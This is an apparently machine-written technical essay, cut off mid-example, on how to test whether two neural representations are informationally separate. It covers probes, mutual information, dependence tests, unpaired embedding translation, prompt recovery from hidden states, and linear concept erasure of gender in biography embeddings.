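# How to test whether two learned representations are informationally separate

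## What it means for two representations to be separate

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into a succession of vectors (lists of numbers). The vector that a trained network computes at a given layer, or at the output of an encoder, is a representation of the input, which some authors call a latent. Researchers often want to know whether one representation carries information about another. An employer might need a representation of job applicants that contains no information about their gender. A safety researcher might claim that the part of a language model that detects harmful requests is isolated from the rest. The usual evidence for such a claim is that someone tried to predict one vector from the other and did badly.

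The instrument for this is a probe, a model which one trains on a frozen representation to predict a label or a second representation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the representation, W and b are the weights and the offset that the probe learns, and g either leaves the result alone (for numerical targets) or converts it into class probabilities (for labels). Nonlinear probes put one or more hidden layers in place of W. For numerical targets the customary score is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains:

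R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the target)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On data outside the training set, the score can fall below 0.

In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) infer separation from a low R². They start from two-dimensional maps of image collections and other data, in which each item has a position y, and train an encoder to produce a code z of 16 numbers that holds whatever the map loses. To keep y out of z, they train the encoder against a second network, which is trained to predict y from z. They then fit a new regression network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, from z to y. Across four datasets and two mapping methods, its R² on held-out data was between 0.011 and 0.201, compared with 0.402 to 0.968 for encoders trained without the opposing network. They conclude that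 the codes are "indeed independent" of the map. The opposing network clearly made y much harder for the regression to predict, but whether the conclusion follows depends on which of at least three meanings of "independent" is intended.

### Three senses of "separate"

Two random variables X and Y are statistically independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their marginal distributions, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. Learning X then does not change the probability of any value of Y. The definition does not involve probes, and it rules out every kind of statistical relation between X and Y.

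Guardedness is weaker than independence because it only concerns what a given class of probes can predict. A representation guards a variable against a class of probes when no probe in that class predicts the variable better than a constant guess that ignores the representation. *LEACE* (2023), a method for deleting a concept from a representation, uses this definition. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also uses it, but allows a small tolerance. Guardedness depends on the class of probes, so a representation may guard gender against linear probes (linear guardedness) even though a probe with one hidden layer can predict it. Independence implies guardedness against every class, since an independent representation gives a predictor no information about the variable, but guardedness against one class does not imply independence, as the examples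 below show.

The remaining sense concerns interventions on the network. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) define an intervention as replacing the rule that sets one or more of a system's variables. They call an intervention on a feature isolated when it does not change the effects of other features. A feature here is a direction in a language model's internal space that stands for a concept, and the representation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. In their model, raising the coefficient of feature j by δ shifts the reading along feature k by δ times the inner product of the two directions, so the shift is zero when the directions are at right angles. They therefore retrained a dictionary of 65,536 features, placed inside Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, with a penalty on overlapping directions. In one demonstration,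 they used a word problem about letters to friends and replaced the feature for the name Mike with one tied to the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still arrived at the correct answer of 624 pages.

Perpendicularity is a geometric property and doesn't determine whether two features are statistically independent. Two features with perpendicular directions can switch on together in almost every text, and then the coefficient of one predicts the coefficient of the other. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) builds a theory on this distinction. It characterises the factors behind an image by how each acts on the pixels. In the strictest version, no two factors affect the same pixel. This property holds however the data are reweighted, even if the reweighting makes the factors statistically dependent. For example, if two balls are on opposite sides of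 a frame, moving one never changes the other's pixels, but in a film where they usually rise and fall together, the height of one predicts the height of the other well.

A representation can also hold information that no later computation uses, so a successful probe does not show that the model relies on what the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from the language model BERT's representations and measured how its word predictions changed. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after the removal is ambiguous, because the network may have kept a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer.

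### Independence in bits

Mutual information puts a size on statistical dependence. Write H(Y) for the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about its value in bits, and H(Y | X) for the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so a variable that reveals the outcome shares 1 bit with the flip.

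The data processing inequality governs what a network can do with this information. If T comes from X alone, by any computation, with or without random noise from elsewhere, then for every variable Z

I(T; Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

By the data processing inequality, processing a representation cannot add information about Z. *LEACE* applies this to a network, whose output can hold no more information about a concept than the hidden states from which it is computed. A real proof of independence would therefore be very valuable. If a layer shares no information with gender, no later layer that depends only on that layer can recover gender, and neither can any attacker, with any amount of computing power. However, many architectures have connections that skip layers, so later layers may still receive information about gender that bypasses the layer under study.

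### Uncorrelated and dependent

Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Since XY = X³, both X and XY have mean 0, so the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is 0. The correlation is therefore also 0, and the best linear regression of Y on X is a flat line with an R² of 0. But X determines Y completely. Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. Knowing X removes all of that uncertainty, so X and Y share 0.918 bits of information.

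A nonlinear probe can predict Y from X with an R² of 1 by learning to square X. In the other direction, no probe, however large, can achieve an R² above 0. X is 0 when Y is 0, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when Y is 1, so the average of X is 0 in both cases and the best prediction under squared error is always 0. Yet X and Y still share 0.918 bits of information. A probe that output probabilities for the three values of X would detect this dependence, because X is certain to be 0 when Y is 0. Squared-error regression estimates only the average of the target, so it misses any dependence that affects only the spread. The regression in *LCIP* was nonlinear, so it could capture the curve in this example, but it had the same limitation with spread.

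*Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) uses a training objective that pushes the correlations among a network's latent variables towards zero. On synthetic data, the latents were uncorrelated, but the model had learned mixtures of the coefficients that generated the data. The paper warns that zero correlation does not imply independence.

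The squaring example also shows that independence depends on the distribution of inputs, not just on the function. If Y = X² and X is −1 or 1 with equal odds, Y is always 1, so the two are independent. If X is instead 0 or 1 with equal odds, X and Y are identical, so their correlation is 1 and they share one bit of information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about the claim that networks store concepts as directions, which it considers well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and an evaluation dataset. A claim of separation needs the same particulars, because two representations that are independent across film reviews may be strongly dependent across legal contracts.

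### The exclusive-or

Let A and B be the outcomes of two independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. C is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so A and C are statistically independent. B and C are independent for the same reason. No test of either pair alone, however powerful, could find a relation. But A and B together determine C, so they jointly share 1 bit of information with it.

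Suppose now that (A, B) is a two-number representation and C is a property it should not reveal. An auditor who checks each coordinate separately will pass the representation. An auditor who fits a linear regression to both coordinates will also pass it, because each coordinate has zero covariance with C and the best weights are therefore zero. The test has to use the whole vector and allow the coordinates to interact.

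A test of separateness also has to measure dependence between the right variables. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are image-generating models whose training penalises dependence among the coordinates of their latent. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports a test of both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A probe identified the digit from the latent 74 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Reducing dependence among the latent's coordinates left much of the dependence between the latent and the digit label in place.

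Ravfogel and colleagues use a geometric version of the exclusive-or. Four equal clusters of points lie in the plane, one in each quadrant, and clusters in opposite quadrants share a label. No straight line separates the labels, so a linear probe gains nothing. But a four-way classifier that is linear up to its final choice of the highest score can identify each point's quadrant, and a linear probe can then predict the label perfectly from the quadrant. This processing adds no mutual information, as the data processing inequality requires, but it lets a linear probe use information that it could not use before. The inequality does not hold in general for what a limited class of probes can extract, so guardedness at one layer need not carry over to the next.

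Lee and colleagues describe a real example, a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of its ownership and whose turn it is. Someone who had seen only the first result could have reported that the network barely represented the stones' colour.

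The coin example also shows that two variables can be statistically independent even when intervening on one changes the other. If a network computes C from A and B, then A and C are independent across inputs, but flipping A while holding B fixed flips C on every input.

### All pairs of functions

The various tests of dependence have a common root in a theorem that *Kernel Angle Dependence Measures for Complex Objects* (2022) takes from a textbook by Jacod and Protter. Apply some bounded continuous function f to X and another, g, to Y. Independence holds exactly when the two results have zero covariance whichever functions one picks:

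cov(f(X), g(Y)) = 0 for every such f and g

If X and Y are independent, then f(X) and g(Y) are also independent, so their covariance is zero. For the converse, let f be 1 when X falls in some set S and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for Y and a set R. These functions are discontinuous, but continuous functions can approximate them as closely as we like. The covariance of f and g is P(X in S and Y in R) − P(X in S)P(Y in R). If it is zero for every S and R, the joint distribution is the product of the distributions of X and Y, which is the definition of independence.

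Ordinary correlation tests only the pair f(x) = x, g(y) = y. In the squaring example, that pair has zero covariance, but f(x) = x² with g(y) = y has a covariance of 2/9, and one pair with nonzero covariance is enough to refute independence. In the exclusive-or example, the dependence shows up when f is a function of both coins together. A regression probe varies f but always uses the target itself as g, which is why predicting X from X² fails for every f.

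*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes how to extend the linear test. The linear test looks for a direction in each representation so that the projections onto the two directions covary as much as possible. Searching over a richer family of functions instead of directions detects nonlinear dependence. HSIC, a kernel measure, works this way. The paper uses the term "witness functions" for functions that expose a dependence.

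The family of functions must still be limited. For any sample of a thousand distinct vectors, some sufficiently jagged function takes any chosen value at each one, so it can match the other variable perfectly even when the two are unrelated. Akbari and colleagues therefore restrict the search to smooth functions and assume that any real dependence is smooth enough for these functions to detect. Other tests restrict the family differently, for example through a probe's architecture or a kernel's width, but every usable test restricts it somehow. A witness that holds up on new data refutes separation, but failing to find one doesn't rule out dependence that only functions outside the family would detect. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded.

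### Testing on a finite sample

Even for the functions it covers, a test uses only a sample, and samples from independent variables show some correlation by chance. The analyst therefore starts with a null hypothesis, a statement assumed true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that X and Y are independent. The analyst picks a statistic that tends to be large under dependence, such as a probe's accuracy or a squared correlation, and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed value exceeds a threshold. By convention, the threshold is often one that independent data would exceed 5 per cent of the time.

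If the statistic involves a trained probe, the score has to come from held-out data, meaning examples the probe was not trained on. A flexible probe can memorise its training pairs and score well on them even when no relation exists.

A permutation test compares the statistic with what chance would produce. Given n pairs (x, y), it keeps the x's in order, shuffles the y's, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this, say, 999 times. Shuffling preserves each variable's values but breaks any link between partners. If the real pairing scores higher than all but a few of the shuffled ones, the result is evidence against independence. The test needs very little theory, but it does require the pairs to be separate draws. Words from the same document are not, so for such data one should shuffle whole documents.

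By this standard, the figures from *LCIP* count against independence. When a probe has learned nothing transferable, its held-out R² is about zero or below, and 0.201 is far above that. Even the lowest value, 0.011, implies a correlation of at least 0.10 between prediction and target on at least one of the two map coordinates, whereas unrelated data with 5,000 held-out pairs would give correlations of around 0.014 in either direction. Wang and colleagues have shown only that the encoder's code predicts average map position poorly, which may well be enough for their image-editing tool.

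A failure to reject independence means little unless we know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real dependence. If the relation is linear, about 800 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true R² of 0.01, but a true R² of 0.0001 requires nearly 80,000 pairs for the same chance. More data does not always help. In the squaring example, a permutation test of plain correlation at the 5 per cent threshold rejects independence in about 0.6 per cent of attempts in large samples, even with a million pairs, compared with about 5 per cent for variables that are independent.

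*Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (2014) describes tests that are consistent against any type of dependence, which means that their power rises to one as the sample grows. Consistency doesn't determine how large a sample is needed to detect a given dependence. *BET on Independence* (2016) gives a family of joint distributions that are all at a total variation distance of 1 from independence, the largest possible, yet members further along the family look arbitrarily close to independent. For any test and any sample size, the test has no power against members far enough along the family. No test is therefore uniformly consistent against all forms of dependence, so an auditor who reports finding no dependence has to say which forms the test would have detected with that many pairs.

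## Two text-embedding models whose vectors look unrelated

A text-embedding model turns each passage of text into a vector, placing passages with similar meanings close together. GTR, built on the T5 network, and GTE, built on BERT, both output 768 numbers, so one can directly compare their vectors for the same text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For GTR and GTE, the average over a large set of texts is 0.04, which makes the two models look unrelated.

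Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless built a translator, vec2vec, that turns GTR vectors into GTE vectors (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*). They trained it without any pairs of vectors from the same text. In 93 per cent of cases, the translated vector was closer to the GTE vector for the same text than to any of 8,191 others.

### How vec2vec learns without pairs

The setup has no pairs because it models an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors from an unknown model and cannot query that model. The attacker knows only that the vectors encode text in, say, English, and can compute vectors for other texts with a second model.

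In vec2vec, each model has an input adapter (A₁ or A₂), a network that converts the model's vectors to a common size. A shared network T then maps the result to a point in a latent space that serves both models. Finally, an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) converts that point into a vector in the style of model 1 or model 2. The translation of a vector u from model 1 to model 2 is therefore

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

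With B₁ in place of B₂, the same route should return u itself.

Training adjusts all of these networks together. Some of the training losses are adversarial. Opposing networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine vectors of the target model, and the translator's loss rises when they succeed. Other opposing networks are trained to distinguish the two models' points in the latent space, and the loss from their success pushes those points into the same region.

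Adversarial losses alone are not enough, because a translator could match the distribution of real vectors perfectly while mapping every text to the wrong vector. Jha and colleagues therefore add three more losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between u and its reconstruction through B₁. The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between u and the result of translating it to model 2 and back. The vector space preservation loss penalizes differences between the inner products of translated vectors and those in the target space.

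They trained each translator on a million text sequences per model, with no overlap between the two sets. Adversarial training is unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. For translation from GTE to GTR, removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the vector space preservation loss or the opposing networks in the latent space reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to 0. A researcher who had tried only one of those versions would have found no usable relation between the two models.

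### How well the translations match

Jha and colleagues evaluated the translators on 65,536 texts, in batches of 8,192. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest vector in the batch is the correct one. Rank is the correct vector's average position when the batch is sorted by similarity to the translation, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance. The naive baseline leaves the vectors unchanged. The other baseline, optimal transport, matches one set of vectors to another in the way that minimizes the total mismatch. It had an easier task than vec2vec because it received the candidate target vectors in advance.

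| Translation | Naive: cosine, top-1, rank | Optimal transport: cosine, top-1, rank | vec2vec: cosine, top-1, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | −0.03, 0%, 4,169 | 0.70, 0%, 2,774 | 0.80, 99%, 1.19 |
| GTR → GTE | 0.04, 0%, 4,081 | 0.85, 0%, 3,071 | 0.87, 93%, 2.31 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.03, 0%, 4,081 | 0.70, 0%, 3,877 | 0.74, 82%, 2.56 |
| GTE → E5 | 0.68, 100%, 1.00 | 0.84, 100%, 1.00 | 0.87, 99%, 5.19 |

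The raw cosine is near zero only when the two models started from different base networks. GTE and E5 both started from BERT, and their vectors match without translation.

The accuracies also give a lower bound on the mutual information. Identifying one item out of 8,192 takes 13 bits. vec2vec picks the right partner 99 per cent of the time from Granite to GTR, so the two vectors must share more than 12 bits, even though their average cosine is −0.03.

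A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. Translating GTR vectors to GTE with optimal transport gave a cosine of 0.85, almost as high as vec2vec's, but a top-1 accuracy of 0. The vectors of any one model share a large common component, so a translated vector can be close to its target and just as close to thousands of other vectors.

The translators did less well on material unlike their training texts. On medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translation from GTE to CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, had an accuracy of 0, though Granite to CLIP reached 35 per cent. Even imperfect translations leaked content. Jha and colleagues ran an existing text-recovery method on translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, the output revealed information from as many as 80 per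 cent of the emails, as judged by a language model.

### A difference of coordinates

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial networks with a much simpler translator, a single matrix that is close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. The method first subtracts each model's average vector and sorts the remaining vectors into 20 clusters per model. It then pairs the two models' clusters so that the similarities among cluster centres in one model match those in the other. Single pairings are often wrong, so the method repeats this process 30 times. It then describes each vector by its similarities to the paired centres, which makes vectors comparable across models, and uses vectors with similar descriptions as rough pairs. Finally, it fits an orthogonal matrix to these pairs, translates the vectors with it, finds better pairs and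 fits again.

Across the 20 translations between five models, top-1 accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent, and the average rank was never worse than 1.10. For translation from E5 to GTR, accuracy was 96 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for vec2vec. Training used about 26,000 sentences per model and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) also matches the results of methods trained on pairs while using few pairs or none.

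If a rotation is enough to map one model's vectors onto the other's, the near-zero cosine was mostly due to a difference of coordinates. Suppose one model outputs (a, b) for a text and another outputs (−b, a), the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. The inner product is −ab + ab = 0, so the cosine is 0 for every text. Yet each vector determines the other, and a linear regression would predict one from the other with an R² of 1. Raw cosine similarity is therefore an even weaker test than a linear probe, whose weights are fitted to the data. An ordinary regression on vectors from both models for the same texts would have revealed the relation between GTR and GTE.

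A network's task doesn't determine its internal coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that one can multiply the vectors at some layer by any invertible matrix and build the inverse into the layers that follow without changing the network's function. So there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same coordinates.

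Separate training on separate data doesn't make representations independent either. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models that had each learned a single language from its own texts. When they used one model's raw vector for a sentence to look up its translation among another model's vectors, they found the right one 0.2 per cent of the time. After one rotation, fitted on roughly 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, they found it 88.7 per cent of the time. CKA, a similarity index that ignores rotations, was 0.713 before and after. They also inserted the English model's rotated vector for one country into the German model as it processed a question about another country's capital. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85 per cent of cases, against about 50 per cent for random vectors.

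Researchers disagree about how far this shared geometry extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for network width and depth and finds little evidence that whole geometries converge, although an item still tends to have the same neighbours in different models. Translating between models without paired vectors requires some common geometry, but their vectors can be statistically dependent without it, because one vector can determine another even if the two models arrange their texts quite differently.

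### Hidden states that determine the prompt

A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for a standard type of language model, the function from prompts to hidden states is injective with probability one. The hidden state here is the final layer's vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word), which the model uses to predict the next token.

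The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, in which the output at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

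For the proof, fix two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state for prompt s when the weights are θ. Consider the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a density hits with probability zero. We can rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, we can choose weights that make the final state a copy of that token's embedding. If they differ earlier, we can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatched token and pass its information to the final state. Random initial weights therefore separate s from s′ with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero,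 the same weights separate all the pairs with probability one.

Training cannot undo this. A step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Except on a set of measure zero, it can stretch or bend the space of weights locally but cannot flatten a region with volume into one with no volume. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, so the probability of a collision is still zero.

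The proof applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that gradient clipping and low-precision weight updates fall outside the guarantee. He treats the ReLU activation function as slightly outside it too, because it has a kink. In his tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no two prompts shared a hidden state at the model's normal precision or after he rounded the states to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions. The smallest final-layer distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

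### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. It needs the state at every position, not just the last. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and finds the second the same way. In the worst case, it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, some of them random strings, it recovered every token from the small language model GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

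Other attacks recover less. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the same model by adjusting a continuous vector until it reproduced the observed state, then searching the vector's nearest neighbours for a matching token. With 600 adjustment steps and 100 candidate tokens, they recovered 35 per cent of ten-token web excerpts exactly. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9 per cent, and with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, 97.5 per cent. Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. The hidden states held the whole text in every run, so the 35 per cent rate was due to limited search rather than missing information.

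### Why two full representations cannot be independent

Let S be a randomly chosen prompt, and let X = f(S) and Y = g(S) be two representations of it, where f and g are deterministic and injective. From X one can in principle work back to S, and from S compute Y, so Y = g(f⁻¹(X)). No uncertainty about Y remains once X is known, and the same holds in reverse. Therefore

I(X; Y) = H(S)

The two representations share all the entropy of the prompt, which is zero only if the prompt is always the same. With 1,024 equally likely prompts, they share 10 bits, regardless of their cosine similarity or the R² of a regression from one to the other.

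If X is injective, it determines the prompt, so it also determines any Y that is a deterministic function of the prompt, even if Y is not injective. X and Y are then independent only if Y never varies. For example, if the output of a detector for harmful requests depends only on the prompt, it cannot be independent of a full hidden state for that prompt unless the detector gives the same output for all the prompts under study.

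For a single attribute Z, such as the writer's gender, a full hidden state holds exactly as much information as the text does, because each can be computed from the other and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(X; Z) = I(S; Z)

A text representation can be informationally separate from Z only if the text contains no information about Z or the representation discards that information. For example, if a researcher draws prompts so that language and topic are independent, a representation that records only the language is independent of one that records only the topic, even though both come from the same text.

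Part of a vector can contain all the information in the whole. Consider a finite set of prompts with different hidden states. For any two of them, the directions along which their states coincide form a hyperplane, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space. In exact arithmetic, projecting onto almost any single direction therefore gives each prompt a different number. The numbers from two such directions determine each other, even if the directions are perpendicular. However, a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so rounding to 16 bits discards information when there are 100,000 prompts to distinguish.

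A claim of separation can also be limited to usable information, meaning the information that certain probes can extract. Such a claim can be true even if the two representations determine each other. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

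## Gender in biographies after linear erasure

Researchers sometimes delete a variable from a representation, and after the best linear methods, a linear probe can recover nothing about it. The usual test bed is Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies from the web. Each is labelled with one of 28 professions and as male or female, a label the dataset's compilers inferred from pronouns. The aim is to remove gender from the vectors that a language model such as BERT computes for these texts while keeping profession. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7 per cent of the time in the version that Akbari and colleagues use. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report that a nonlinear probe on BERT's unedited vectors identifies gender at least 99.4 per cent of the time. A probe for profession is right 80.5 per cent of the time.

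### Earlier linear methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects every vector onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weights. It repeats these steps on the projected vectors until a new classifier can no longer predict gender. This can take dozens or hundreds of rounds, and some researchers have interpreted the number of rounds as the number of dimensions in which a network stores a concept.

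Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, show why this reading is wrong. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of S, and let the representation be (S + N, N). The best linear predictor of the label is the first coordinate minus the second, which equals S. Projecting out the direction (1, −1) leaves the sum of the coordinates, S + 2N. This still has a correlation of 0.45 with S, so a second classifier can still predict the label better than chance, and INLP needs two rounds. INLP needs only one round for the representation (S, N), which holds the same information. In both cases, replacing S with 0 wherever it appears makes the representation independent of the label in a single edit.

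Two other methods need to remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vectors for men and women. R-LACE trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other until the classifier can no longer improve.

### When no linear probe can beat a constant

Let X be the representation and let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent:

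- No linear predictor b + WX has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The average of X is the same for women and men.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training probes, are convex.

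The last two conditions are equivalent because the covariance of a coordinate Xᵢ with Z is P(Z = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ]). This is zero exactly when the average Xᵢ among women equals the average among everyone.

Equal averages imply the first condition for the following reason. By convexity, any linear predictor's average loss on women is at least the loss it would have if it gave every woman its average prediction for women. The same holds for men. The average prediction for women is b + W E[X | Z = 1], which is now the same as for men, so a constant predictor does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant is optimal under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to W must be zero at W = 0. That derivative is proportional to the difference between the two averages, so the averages must be equal.

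LEACE, the method, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. It first subtracts the overall average μ and whitens the vectors, which means multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It then finds the direction along which the whitened vectors covary with gender and keeps only each vector's component along it. Finally, it reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector. If P is the projection onto that direction, then

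r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

With two classes, this simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the average vectors for women and men. Then

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE computes a linear gender score for each biography and moves its vector along the line between the two gender averages by that fraction of the distance between them.

For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates with mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1, and only the first coordinate's average differs by gender. The formula gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, and the mean squared change is 1. Mean projection would set the first coordinate to 0, and the mean squared change would be 2. Both edits achieve linear guardedness, but *LEACE* proves that no affine edit can do so with a smaller mean squared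 change than the LEACE edit.

In practice, LEACE estimates Σ and δ from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that its guarantee therefore holds on that sample but not necessarily on new data. They also warn against testing an eraser with a linear probe on the data used to fit it. The probe will be at chance by construction, so the result provides no evidence about biographies outside the sample.

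### Equal averages with different spreads

Suppose women and men are equally common, and one coordinate of an erased representation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for both groups, but with variance 1 for women and 9 for men. Because the means are equal, a linear regression has an R² of 0 and a logistic regression outputs 50 per cent for everyone.

Values far from zero in either direction are nevertheless more likely to come from men. The two densities cross where

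exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18), so x² = (9/4) ln 3 and |x| ≈ 1.57

Guessing "woman" when |x| is below 1.57 and "man" otherwise is right for 88 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, or 74 per cent overall.

Even a rule that guesses "man" only when x is above 1.57 is right 62 per cent of the time. The rule is a linear classifier, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear probe trained in the usual way would never find this rule.

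The theorem also places no limit on mutual information. For a binary label, LEACE removes one of BERT's 768 directions. Unless two biographies' original vectors differ by an exact multiple of δ, the erased vectors still determine the originals in exact arithmetic, so they hold as much information about gender as before, even though the linear fit has fallen to zero. If the original vectors determine gender completely, the erased vectors still hold 0.996 bits, the label's full entropy.

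### What nonlinear probes recover

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a small example with two groups of two points in the plane. After LEACE, a curved boundary still separates the groups. The paper's method maps each point in one group exactly onto a point in the other, so no attacker can tell the groups apart.

On real biographies, LEACE has almost no effect on how well a nonlinear probe predicts gender. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, took only the surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, compressed BERT's vectors to 128 numbers and applied several erasers. After erasure, they trained a linear gender probe on both professions together, a separate linear probe for each profession, and a network with up to three hidden layers. Their leakage score weights men and women equally, and is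 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. The table also includes Obliviator, the nonlinear eraser of Akbari and colleagues.

| Eraser | Linear leakage overall | Linear leakage within profession | Nonlinear leakage | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 99 | 97% |
| INLP | under 10 | 78 | 94 | 72% |
| R-LACE | under 10 | 95 | 98 | 77% |
| LEACE | under 10 | 95 | 98 | 77% |
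| Obliviator | under 10 | 86 | 93 | 75% |

A leakage of 98 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. Of the seven existing erasers tested, KRaM had the lowest nonlinear leakage, at 77, with a profession accuracy of 68 per cent.

Obliviator's poor score is probably due more to the selection rule than to the method. Pont and Garth considered only settings with linear leakage under 10 and chose the ones that best preserved profession. That rule favours stopping as soon as the linear probe fails, even if a longer run would have removed much more.

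### Leakage within each profession

The table also shows that a linear probe can recover gender almost perfectly after LEACE when it compares surgeons only with surgeons and nurses only with nurses.

To see how this happens, consider 100 biographies, of 45 female nurses, 5 male nurses, 5 female surgeons and 45 male surgeons. Suppose that the representation has just two coordinates, one for gender (+1 for women, −1 for men) and one for profession (+1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons). Applying the LEACE formula sets the gender coordinate to 0 and subtracts 0.8 times gender from the profession coordinate:

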